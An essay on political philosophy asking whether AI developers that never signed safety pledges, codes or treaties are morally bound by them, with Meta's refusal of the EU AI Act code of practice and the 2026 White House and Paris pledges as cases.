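# Binding AI developers to safety rules they never agreed to

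## What it means to be bound without having agreed

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Governments and some of these companies have written rules for building, testing and releasing the systems safely, but not every company has agreed to them. Some developers declined to sign a code, some stayed out of joint pledges, some opposed a safety law before it passed, and some work in countries where no such rules apply. Whether these developers are still obliged to follow the rules is a question for political philosophy as much as for law.

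If a company signs a document saying that it will test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, it is bound because it promised. A rival that signed nothing made no promise, and one company cannot promise on behalf of another. Few people would conclude that the rival may do as it likes, but if it may not, something other than a promise has to explain why.

Philosophers have long worked on a version of this puzzle that concerns citizens and the law rather than companies and safety rules. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates explains why he will not run away from an Athenian death sentence, and his reasons already include agreement, fairness and the debt he owes the city for his upbringing. The modern term for the subject, "political obligation", apparently dates from lectures that T. H. Green gave at Oxford in 1879–80, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political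 Obligation* (2007). Most citizens never agreed to obey the laws of the country they were born in, so this literature is largely about obligation without agreement. It is the best available source of arguments about AI developers' obligations, though not all of them carry over.

### Pledges, codes, statutes and treaties

A safety regime, meaning a set of rules on how companies build, test and release advanced AI, can take four forms.

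- A pledge is a public promise, usually with no penalty for breaking it beyond embarrassment. Several AI companies made joint safety commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, further joint pledges followed in 2026, and some developers stayed out.
- A code is a written set of practices that a public body draws up or sponsors and that companies may choose to sign. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models, which Meta refused to sign.
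- A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it applies to everyone who falls within its terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is an example.
- A treaty is an agreement between states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, puts its duties on the states that join, and a company feels them only through what its government then does.

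Not having agreed means something different for a pledge, a statute and a treaty. A company that stays out of a pledge has declined to join. A company that fought a statute and lost was never offered that choice, because a legislature does not need the consent of those it regulates. A treaty requires the agreement of governments, so a company may be inside or outside the regime without having done anything.

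### Law, obedience and force

"Is the company bound?" runs together several things that can come apart.

A legal obligation is whatever a legal system in force requires. Saying that someone has one reports a social fact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and can be true even under a tyranny whose subjects have no moral reason to obey. Legal obligations don't depend on agreement or nationality, so a foreign firm has them in any state whose jurisdiction it falls within. For AI developers, this part is often the easiest to settle. A statute in force creates a legal obligation for every developer it covers, but a company that never made a pledge has no legal obligation under it.

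A duty to obey the law is a moral duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* describes it as a duty to do what the law requires because the law requires it. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent, since it does not depend on the merits of the particular rule. Suppose a statute gives developers ten days to report a serious accident with a model. Ordinary morality may require a company to warn people promptly, but it does not set the deadline at ten days rather than twelve. If a company reports on the twelfth day and the delay harms no one, any wrong it has done can only lie in the disobedience. Some philosophers doubt that disobedience is much of a wrong in itself. M. B. E. Smith argued in 1973 that running a stop sign on an empty road is a trivial offence at most, and that murder is no worse for also being illegal. He concluded that any duty to obey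 is very weak, though his examples could equally show that there is no such duty.

A right to enforce is moral permission to compel compliance. Wellman and Simmons (2005), in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, take opposite sides on whether states may coerce the people who live in them and whether those people must obey. On the traditional view, states may coerce people if and only if those people have a duty to obey. Klosko, in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, states the concern behind this view, which is that a state treats people unjustly when it forces them to obey without their being morally required to. Others reject the link between enforcement and obedience. Kent Greenawalt holds that a legitimate government may make and enforce law, and that citizens owe it non-interference but not obedience. Thomas Christiano replied that disobedience is interference. A batter who refuses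 to leave the box after being called out interferes with the game, even if he never tried to stop the umpire from making the call. William Edmundson answered this objection by narrowing the duty, so that people must only refrain from obstructing the officials who administer and enforce the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is then unclear why someone with no duty to pay a tax must stand aside when the collector comes to seize the money.

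The tax case is hard because the person facing the collector threatens nobody. Safety rules often apply to people who do threaten others, and there the separation looks much less strange. Health officials may quarantine a traveller who carries a dangerous infection, even though he has done nothing wrong and may sincerely think the order is mistaken. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, also objects to the separation because states claim to be owed obedience, not merely to have permission to control people as zookeepers control animals. That fairly describes what states claim, but it does not show that they lack the more modest permission when the danger is real.

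Three questions follow, and they apply to any developer and any regime:

- May anyone enforce the rule against the company?
- Must the company comply because it is the rule?
- Would the company have the underlying duty if there were no rule?

Almost any combination of answers is possible. A company might have no duty to obey a testing rule just because it is a rule, but still have a duty to test because releasing an untested system would be reckless whatever the law says. In the reporting example, the ten-day limit fails the last question, but the duty to warn may pass it.

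A rule can create a new reason to comply that is separate from any duty to obey. Nobody has a duty to drive on the right until a rule or custom settles the matter, but once other drivers keep right, driving on the left endangers them. R. M. Hare gave the example of typhus, where my own habits hardly affect whether the disease spreads if few other people keep themselves free of lice. Once a law has led nearly everyone else to do so, my refusal can defeat the effort to stop the disease. A developer that holds out when all its competitors have accepted a restriction may be in a similar position. Its reason to comply would then depend on the rule's existence and on other companies' compliance, without being a duty to obey.

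### Candidate grounds

If a developer is not bound by its signature, defenders of a safety regime need another reason why it is bound. One option is to extend consent to include tacit consent, which a company gives through its conduct, such as entering a market. Another is the principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart stated in its modern form in 1955. Under this principle, those who benefit from others' restraint under shared rules owe the same restraint in return.

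Hypothetical consent is the agreement that reasonable parties would give under fair conditions, whether or not anyone gave it. Simmons argues that this is not really consent, because the obligation is justified by the merits of the arrangement. He therefore groups it with natural duties, which people owe to everyone whatever they have agreed to or received. The best known is John Rawls's duty to support just institutions. An appeal to democratic authority is based on procedure. People disagree about what the rule should be, and a legislature that gives each of them an equal say may settle it for all, including the losers. The argument from risk imposition starts from what the developer does to other people. Simmons lists injuring another person, along with promising, among the voluntary acts that create moral requirements. The argument from risk extends this to acts that expose people to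 a serious chance of injury, even if the injury never comes.

### Philosophical anarchism

Philosophical anarchists think that no ground of this kind supports a general duty to obey the law, even in a decent democracy. Unlike political anarchists, they do not conclude that we should abolish the state. Their view is about the most favourable starting point in the literature for a developer that never consented, so it makes a useful test. If a duty holds even on the anarchists' premises, a company cannot escape it by pointing out that it never agreed to the rules.

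Robert Paul Wolff's *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970) makes the boldest argument. It separates authority, which is the right to command and be obeyed, from power. A gunman has the power to take my wallet but no right to it. Obeying, in Wolff's strict sense, means doing what someone says because he says it. But Wolff holds that every person who can choose and reason has an obligation to take responsibility for her own actions, which includes working out for herself what she ought to do. Someone who obeys in the strict sense has stopped working this out for herself. So the right to be obeyed conflicts with what Wolff calls the primary obligation of autonomy, however good the state may be. The only exception he allows is a direct democracy in which every citizen has approved every law.

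Wolff thought that people could still have reason to do what officials tell them. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because confusion would lead to deaths. She is not acknowledging the captain's authority, since she would do the same, for the same reason, if a fellow passenger had started giving the orders and the others were obeying him.

Most philosophers reject Wolff's argument from autonomy. If autonomy always took priority, promises and contracts would be as suspect as laws, and Wolff himself allows that a patient may sensibly let her doctor decide her treatment. Even A. John Simmons, the other leading philosophical anarchist, thinks the argument fails.

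Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, takes the main proposed grounds of political obligation one at a time and checks whether ordinary citizens meet their conditions. He finds that consent does bind, but that very few people other than naturalised citizens have given it. He accepts fair play and gratitude as valid principles but thinks they would bind citizens only in states very unlike the existing ones. He also accepts a duty to support just institutions, but it gives a person as much reason to support a just foreign state as her own. Simmons concludes that most citizens have no special obligation to obey. This conclusion depends on his list of grounds being complete. Other philosophers share his doubts about the existing theories but do not draw his conclusion, because failing to explain a duty does not prove that there is none.

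Simmons leaves many moral duties in place, and this matters most for AI. Disobedience nearly always affects someone, and people have duties to one another as persons whether or not they have any as citizens. Assault and fraud would be wrong even if no law prohibited them. People also make plans expecting others to obey the law, which gives others some reason not to upset those plans. Simmons even keeps a duty to support just government where this requires little sacrifice. He rejects only the presumption that an act is wrong because the authorities forbade it.

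Simmons accepts that governments normally have no right to be obeyed or to punish disobedience, but he distinguishes having a right from being justified. A government with no right to command may still be justified in acting when, for instance, the need for order outweighs the rights it overrides. If a right to enforce means only a moral permission, it is closer to this justification than to the stronger right he denies. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model it is about to release would help an amateur make a pathogen. An anarchist of Simmons's sort can say that the release would be wrong and that officials may stop it, and still deny that the company owes those officials any deference.

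But the permission comes from the danger of the act, not from the official position of the person who steps in, so someone has to make the case again each time. That is easy enough for the pathogen but much harder for the ten-day reporting limit, and filing dates, forms and thresholds make up a good part of any real safety statute.

### A company in the citizen's place

These arguments are about human beings, whereas a company is an artificial agent. It exists because a legal system lets people register it, and own property, make contracts and go to court in its name. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have moral duties of its own. For most purposes the dispute does not need to be settled, because someone who doubts that it can may read "the company must test its model" as "the people who direct the company must make sure that it does".

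The more important differences concern leaving and conscience. David Hume argued against tacit consent that a poor artisan who knows no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave his country, so his staying does not show that he consents. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and must now accept the captain's authority or jump into the sea. Travel has become easier since, but Simmons, as Klosko reports, adds that people who leave a country must leave behind much of what they value most, such as family, friends and culture.

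The objection that staying doesn't show consent when leaving is hard is weaker for an AI developer than for a citizen. A company can decline to sell in a market or open its next laboratory in another country, and its lawyers can explain what staying will involve. The objection still has some force, because leaving a large market can mean losing a great deal of revenue, and data centres can't be moved. A developer's mobility also lets it escape the rules by leaving.

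Conscience matters here because Wolff's argument from autonomy depends on a person who deliberates about right and wrong and would betray something in herself by letting someone else do it for her. A company has procedures for reaching decisions, but it has no conscience that an order could violate and no life of its own that a law could distort. So the argument hardly applies to a company, however strong it is for people.

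Defenders of regulation also lose two arguments when the law binds a corporation rather than a person. Socrates could say that he owed Athens obedience because it had raised and educated him, and some philosophers still hold that membership in a political community creates a duty to obey, much as being a son or a sister creates family duties. Either argument would be odd applied to a corporation, and odder still if the rules came from a foreign country where the corporation only has customers.

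However, a company's owners and staff are persons with rights. A fine on the company comes out of its shareholders' money. A ban on releasing a model may also stop researchers from publishing their work, and an inspection may involve officials reading employees' messages. Staff also can't move as easily as their employer, so an engineer with children at school is closer to Hume's artisan than the company is. She also has her own conscience, so Wolff's argument applies fully to her, and it covers her managers' orders as much as the state's.

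These are good reasons to limit penalties and searches, and to consider how any safety rule burdens the people in the company. They are weaker reasons for a general exemption for the company, because none of its owners or engineers, acting alone, would have been free to expose strangers to serious danger, and registering a company does not give them that freedom.

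## Meta's refusal to sign the European Union's code of practice

On 18 July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the European Union's new code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for other products. Most of its large American and European rivals signed. Meta looks like a clear example of a company that has not agreed to a safety regime, since it had the chance to sign and publicly refused. But it also does business in Europe, and one of the oldest arguments about political obligation treats such conduct as a form of consent.

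### The code and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the policy a developer must have for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, names Meta's Llama as one of the models this chapter concerns, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini.

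In a short statement, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also predicted that it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them, a concern that some of those companies had already raised. His objections were to the code, and he did not dispute that the Act applies to Meta. He used the Act as the standard for what a code may fairly contain.

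xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the safety and security chapter and nothing else. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported.

Euronews (2025) counted about 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, which could explain the smaller number, but the Commission also warns that its list can be out of date. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is still missing, as are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

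In July 2026, Meta said it would join a different code under the EU AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents this as a continuation of labelling work that the company announced in February 2024. The 2025 refusal therefore seems to have been a judgement about one document rather than a general rejection of European rules.

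### What the refusal changes

The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the code of practice. Its Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, explains that a provider is anyone who develops such a model and puts it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Article 2 covers providers wherever they are based, as long as the model goes on the market in the Union. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

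Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. Meta has released many of its models under licences that let others download and adapt them, but this gives it only limited relief. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation duties, but those with systemic risk are not, and the copyright policy and training summary are still compulsory for all open-source models.

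The code comes in under Article 56, which provides for codes of practice as an aid to compliance. A company that signs can point to its adherence as a way of showing that it meets Articles 53 and 55, although Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance. A company that refuses has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. The European Commission has set out what that involves:

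- The company reports its own safety measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It explains how those measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code.
- It may face more requests for information, and more requests for access to evaluate its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it works.

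xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, and Meta for everything.

The code still matters to Meta, because a gap analysis compares a company's measures with the code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. This gives some support to Kaplan's worry. If the code does go further than the Act, a company that the AI Office measures against it may have to do more than the legislature required. Meta is still allowed to show that some other measure satisfies the Act.

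*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the United States government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the Commission did so by threats, those companies' consent does not bind them. The additional requests for information for non-signatories are a weak basis for the accusation, since a regulator needs to ask more questions of a company that has devised its own method. Bertuzzi also reports that signatories could expect smaller fines, which is harder to defend. If two companies break the same article in the same way and only one has signed, a larger fine for the other looks like a penalty for not signing. The Commission could answer that a company that tried to follow an approved code was less at fault, but that would have to be true of the particular company.

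The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

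The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, later said it had sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. The safety questions covered how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

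Virkkunen has confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies received questions, so the requests seem to have gone to both signatories and non-signatories. It is not public whether Meta received any, and the company did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Some of the best-documented pressure since then has been on companies that signed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of their recent safety incidents.

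### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

Meta has a legal obligation to comply with Articles 53 and 55. It is harder to say whether Meta has also agreed to comply in a way that would give it a moral duty to obey. Meta refused to sign the code, and nobody asks companies to sign a statute, so it has not expressly consented and any consent would have to be tacit.

John Locke gave the classic account of tacit consent in section 119 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). He argues that someone who owns land in a country consents to obey its laws for as long as he holds the land, as does someone who takes lodgings for a week or merely travels freely on the highway. He then extends this to anyone within the territory, which would include prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this stretches the idea of consent too far.

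Locke's next few sections get less attention but fit a foreign company fairly well. Locke writes that a person who has consented only tacitly may sell what he has and leave, which ends his obligation. Tacit consent also doesn't make him a member of the society. A foreigner may live under another government all his life, enjoy its protection and have to obey its laws, and still be a foreigner. A California developer that sells in Germany has much the same relationship with German and European law.

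Hume used the sleeping passenger to reply to Locke's account of residents. In the same essay, he says that the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. He thought this helped his case, because governments rely less on the loyalty of such settlers than on that of people born there, who never consented to anything. Still, it means that the best-known critic of tacit consent accepted that a newcomer who knows the rules can give it.

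Simmons, the philosophical anarchist, also accepts that people can consent by keeping quiet. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that the next meeting will be on a different day and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to the change. The conditions Simmons draws from cases like this come down roughly to three. The person has to be aware that the situation calls for consent and that silence will count as giving it. There has to be a real chance to refuse, with a recognised way to do it and a deadline. And the consequences of refusing can't be so bad that nobody could reasonably be expected to refuse.

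Simmons argues that ordinary residents fail these conditions because their government never asks them to choose in a situation where they understand that staying will count as consent. He also thinks that Locke confuses consenting with accepting a benefit. The traveller may owe something for using a good road, but that debt would not show that he had agreed to anything.

### Selling in Europe as a way of agreeing

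Meta certainly knows the rules. The Act became law in 2024, a year before the duties for general-purpose models began, and Kaplan said the company had carefully reviewed the code. But Simmons's first condition also requires Meta to understand that putting a model on the European market counts as agreeing to follow the Act, and the Act does not present it that way. It imposes duties on anyone who puts a model on the market, whether or not they agree, as statutes normally do. A company could honestly reply that it expected regulation but never thought it was making a promise.

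Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider from outside the Union must formally appoint a representative inside it to deal with the AI Office and answer questions about the provider's compliance. This appointment is the nearest thing to a signature, but because it is mandatory, a company may make it simply to avoid penalties.

Meta's chance to refuse is much clearer. *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure* (Ogouchi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Muse, a Meta agent that handles chores such as renewing insurance, was available only in the United States and Canada. In November, Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) announced its launch for British adults. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that on 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it of a coming launch in the EU. These launches show that Meta enters markets one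 at a time and in an order of its choosing. They don't show why the EU had to wait, since an agent that reads people's email has to satisfy privacy and platform laws as well as the AI Act.

In 2024 companies were more open about their reasons. Meta withheld a set of Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Apple delayed several AI features for its European customers because of a competition law, and released them the following year. Both companies kept selling their other products there in the meantime. Hume's passenger did not have this freedom, since he could not leave the ship for one part of the voyage and stay aboard for the rest.

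The Act's duties apply to each model a company releases, not to the company merely for being present in Europe. Arab48 reports that a model's type and release date affect which obligations apply, and that models already on the market before August 2025 received a transitional period. Each new model therefore requires a new decision, which the company makes knowing the rules. A company already operating in Europe in 2024 might otherwise fairly claim to be in the passenger's position, because it was there before anyone announced the rules. The year between the Act's becoming law and the start of these duties also comes close to the definite period for refusal that Simmons has in mind.

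Meta's licence for its downloadable image-reading Llama models withheld permission from people and companies based in the EU, but a licence can't prevent copies from reaching the EU. If copies circulate there against the developer's terms, that isn't evidence that the developer agreed to European rules.

A developer that withholds a model from the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants gives up revenue and perhaps some ground to its competitors. For a company of Meta's size this is an ordinary commercial loss, and Meta has borne such losses before for particular products. A young company in Paris or Berlin has its staff, premises and first customers all in the EU, so leaving would be much closer to emigration. A duty based on tacit consent would therefore be stronger for Meta than for the start-up, which is an odd result when the Act treats both alike.

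A company that sells in Europe while announcing that it doesn't consent is probably like a diner who orders a meal and says he doesn't agree to pay for it. The diner still owes the money, because he accepted an offer whose terms he knew and can't change them by objecting. Simmons's board meeting is probably a worse comparison, because a member who spoke up there would not have agreed to the new date.

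A restaurant owner can set the price of a meal because the food is hers. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer argued in 1989 that theories of territorial consent assume something similar about the state. A government can treat presence as consent only if it already has authority over the territory, so that authority can't come from the consent. If a criminal gang announced that everyone who trades in its district agrees to pay it, shopkeepers who stayed open would owe it nothing, even if they understood the announcement and could easily move. The European Union differs from the gang because of its institutions and how they make law, not because Meta decided to release a model.

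If the EU has the authority to set terms for its market, there is a fairly good case that a company releasing a model there has a contract-like obligation to comply with the Act. By entering the market, the company accepted the Act's terms, including provisions that no general moral duty would produce, such as publishing a training summary in the prescribed form. Simmons's scepticism about citizens' obligations would not protect the company, because he agrees that consent binds those who give it. The argument is weakest on the awareness condition, and a company that sincerely saw compliance as a cost of doing business might escape the obligation on that ground. Enforcement is easier to justify, because when the Commission restricts a model's access to the market, it takes back something the company received by entering.

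The argument does not extend to the code. Meta had expressly refused it through a procedure the Commission set up, so selling in Europe afterward can't count as accepting it. Consent also can't show whether Meta would have a duty to test its models if the Act did not exist, since there would be no terms to accept.

### The corporate charter

Another version of the consent argument is based on a company's registration. Registration makes the company a legal person and usually gives its owners limited liability, so shareholders can lose what they invested but are not personally responsible for the company's debts. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation an artificial being that has only the properties its charter gives it. On this view, people who ask the state for these privileges accept regulation in return, and anyone who dislikes the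 terms can do business in their own name.

Limited liability gives the argument some force for AI. If a model causes more damage than its developer can pay for, the victims bear the rest, while the shareholders keep any dividends already paid to them. A state that protects investors this way has a good reason to ask the company to take precautions.

One difficulty is that Meta's parent company received its charter from an American state and owes the EU nothing for it. But European courts recognise the company as a legal person and respect its shareholders' limited liability, so it enjoys some of the same privileges there by permission. The US Supreme Court considered permission of this sort in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) and held that a corporation from one state had no right to do business in another, which could exclude it completely or admit it on conditions.

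Five years later, in *Home Insurance Company v. Morse* (1874), the Court rejected a condition that Wisconsin placed on insurance companies from other states. Wisconsin admitted them only if they promised not to move lawsuits from its courts to the federal ones. The Court refused to hold a company to that promise, even though the company had signed it. A state's power to refuse a privilege altogether therefore does not allow it to grant the privilege on any terms it likes.

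If the EU admitted AI developers only if they promised never to criticise the Commission, a developer that made this promise to enter the market would not be doing wrong by breaking it. A condition is easier to defend when it is connected with access to the market or with the harm that the business could do. Most of what Articles 53 and 55 require seems to pass this test, since evaluating a dangerous model and reporting accidents are obviously connected with selling the model to the public. A fine based on worldwide turnover is less closely connected with selling in the EU, because much of that turnover comes from sales elsewhere, though a fine based only on European sales might be too small to deter the largest companies.

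This reply also weakens the charter argument somewhat. If the company has to comply only when the conditions are reasonable, its duty to comply may depend mostly on their reasonableness and rather little on its having accepted them. The argument then starts to turn into an argument from hypothetical consent.

The argument that companies agree to obey future laws in exchange for limited liability also fits modern companies poorly. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures often granted charters one at a time, for a particular bridge or canal, and could bargain over each. Founders now fill in a form and pay a fee, and few would see this as a promise to obey AI laws that do not yet exist. Two researchers who trained a model as an ordinary partnership, without limited liability, would not have made this bargain, but their model would be just as dangerous.

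### Customers and strangers

A company that enters the European market comes much closer to agreeing to its rules than a person who was born in Europe and stayed. But this consent covers only the market the company has entered. Locke argued that a traveller owes obedience to a country's government while he is on its roads, and by the same reasoning a developer that never offers a model in the EU has not consented to EU rules.

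Even when a developer enters the EU market, its agreement is with the EU, which gives it access to European customers. People elsewhere may benefit, since a test that exposes a model's skill with pathogens is as useful to someone in Lagos as to someone in Lyon, and the developer may well release the same model in both places. But the person in Lagos was not part of the agreement. If the developer withdrew the model from Europe, the duty it took on by entering would lapse. She could still face the same risk from the same model, and the developer's dealings with the EU would give her no grounds for complaint.

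## The joint safety pledges of 2026 and the companies that stayed out

In the autumn of 2026, AI developers signed two joint safety pledges, one in Washington and one in Paris. A company can come under the EU's AI Act by entering the EU market, but the pledges cover no territory, so entering a market cannot bring a company under their terms. The companies that stayed out went on doing business as before, which does not look like agreement. If they owe anything under the pledges, they presumably owe it to the signatories, and it would have to be because they benefit from what the signatories do.

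### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. They did so after a summer in which AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, in which the companies commit themselves to four layers of control:

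- internal controls that monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

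The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they chose no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the document creates no new regulatory requirements. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

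Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", and for the six signatories he is probably right. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the signatories wrote of what companies "should" do, which is weaker than a promise. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes their added statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A signatory that never hired an auditor would therefore have broken its word.

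Executives from Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir attended the same White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They have no promise to break, since attending the lunch did not amount to making one, but it is not clear that they refused to make one either.

### The Paris Call

Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists them from an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s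 Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

The signatories pledged to develop a common approach to evaluating advanced models, to hold everyone in the field to principles of responsibility and accountability, and to share information for early warning. According to the French presidency's summary, reported in Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers are to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The presidency announced no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk.

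Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both pledges. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed only the first, Microsoft signed only the second, and Amazon signed neither. The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, so a company missing from its list may just not have signed yet.

### Hart and Rawls on doing one's share

Hart set out the principle of fair play briefly in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to restraint from those who benefit. Hart stressed that those who benefit owe this restraint to the participants, even where officials enforce the rules. If the principle applies to the Paris Call, Google owes restraint to Mistral and Anthropic rather than to President Macron.

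John Rawls stated the conditions more exactly in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). He described a just scheme that benefits everyone, works only if nearly everyone cooperates, and requires some sacrifice from each person. In such a scheme, any one person could enjoy the benefits without doing his part, as long as the others did theirs. Rawls held that someone who has accepted the benefits must do his part when his turn comes. If he doesn't, he is a free rider and acts wrongly, even if he never promised anything and the scheme survives without him.

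### Six firms and one rule

In a hypothetical industry of six firms, following a safety rule costs a firm 10 units of money. Each firm that complies makes the industry safer and better trusted, which is worth 4 units to every firm, including itself. If *n* firms comply, each of them nets 4*n* − 10 and each of the others nets 4*n*.

| Firms complying | Each complier nets | Each outsider nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
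| 0 | n/a | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 14 | n/a |

If five of the six firms comply, each of the five nets 10 and the sixth nets 20. If the sixth also complies, all six net 14. Complying brings the sixth firm another 4 but costs it 10, so it loses 6, however many of the others comply. Every firm is in the same position. If each considers only its own accounts, none complies and they all get 0, although each would prefer the 14 it would get if all six complied.

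Self-interest therefore keeps the sixth firm out unless the others can punish or exclude it. Under the principle of fair play, it should join anyway. Its gain of 20 comes entirely from the other five, who paid 50 between them, and its joining would give each of them another 4. It would give up only the extra profit from not following a rule that the others follow, and would still be 14 better off than if nobody had started the scheme.

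The duty disappears when fewer than three firms take part. A firm that complies alone loses 6, and two firms that comply lose 2 each. The compliers do better than they would with no scheme only when there are at least three of them. With fewer, the scheme isn't mutually beneficial, so Rawls's conditions fail, even though the outsiders still gain from it.

### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick thought the principle was mistaken. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public-address system and assign each person, including you, one day of running it. On their days, people play records, read out the news and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, because people can't give others a benefit and then demand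 something in return.

The six companies at the White House are a little like these neighbours. If their auditors and board committees lead people to trust AI more, and Amazon sells more AI services as a result, Amazon will have received a benefit it did not ask for and could not easily refuse. The sixth firm in the invented industry could likewise say that nobody asked whether it wanted its 20.

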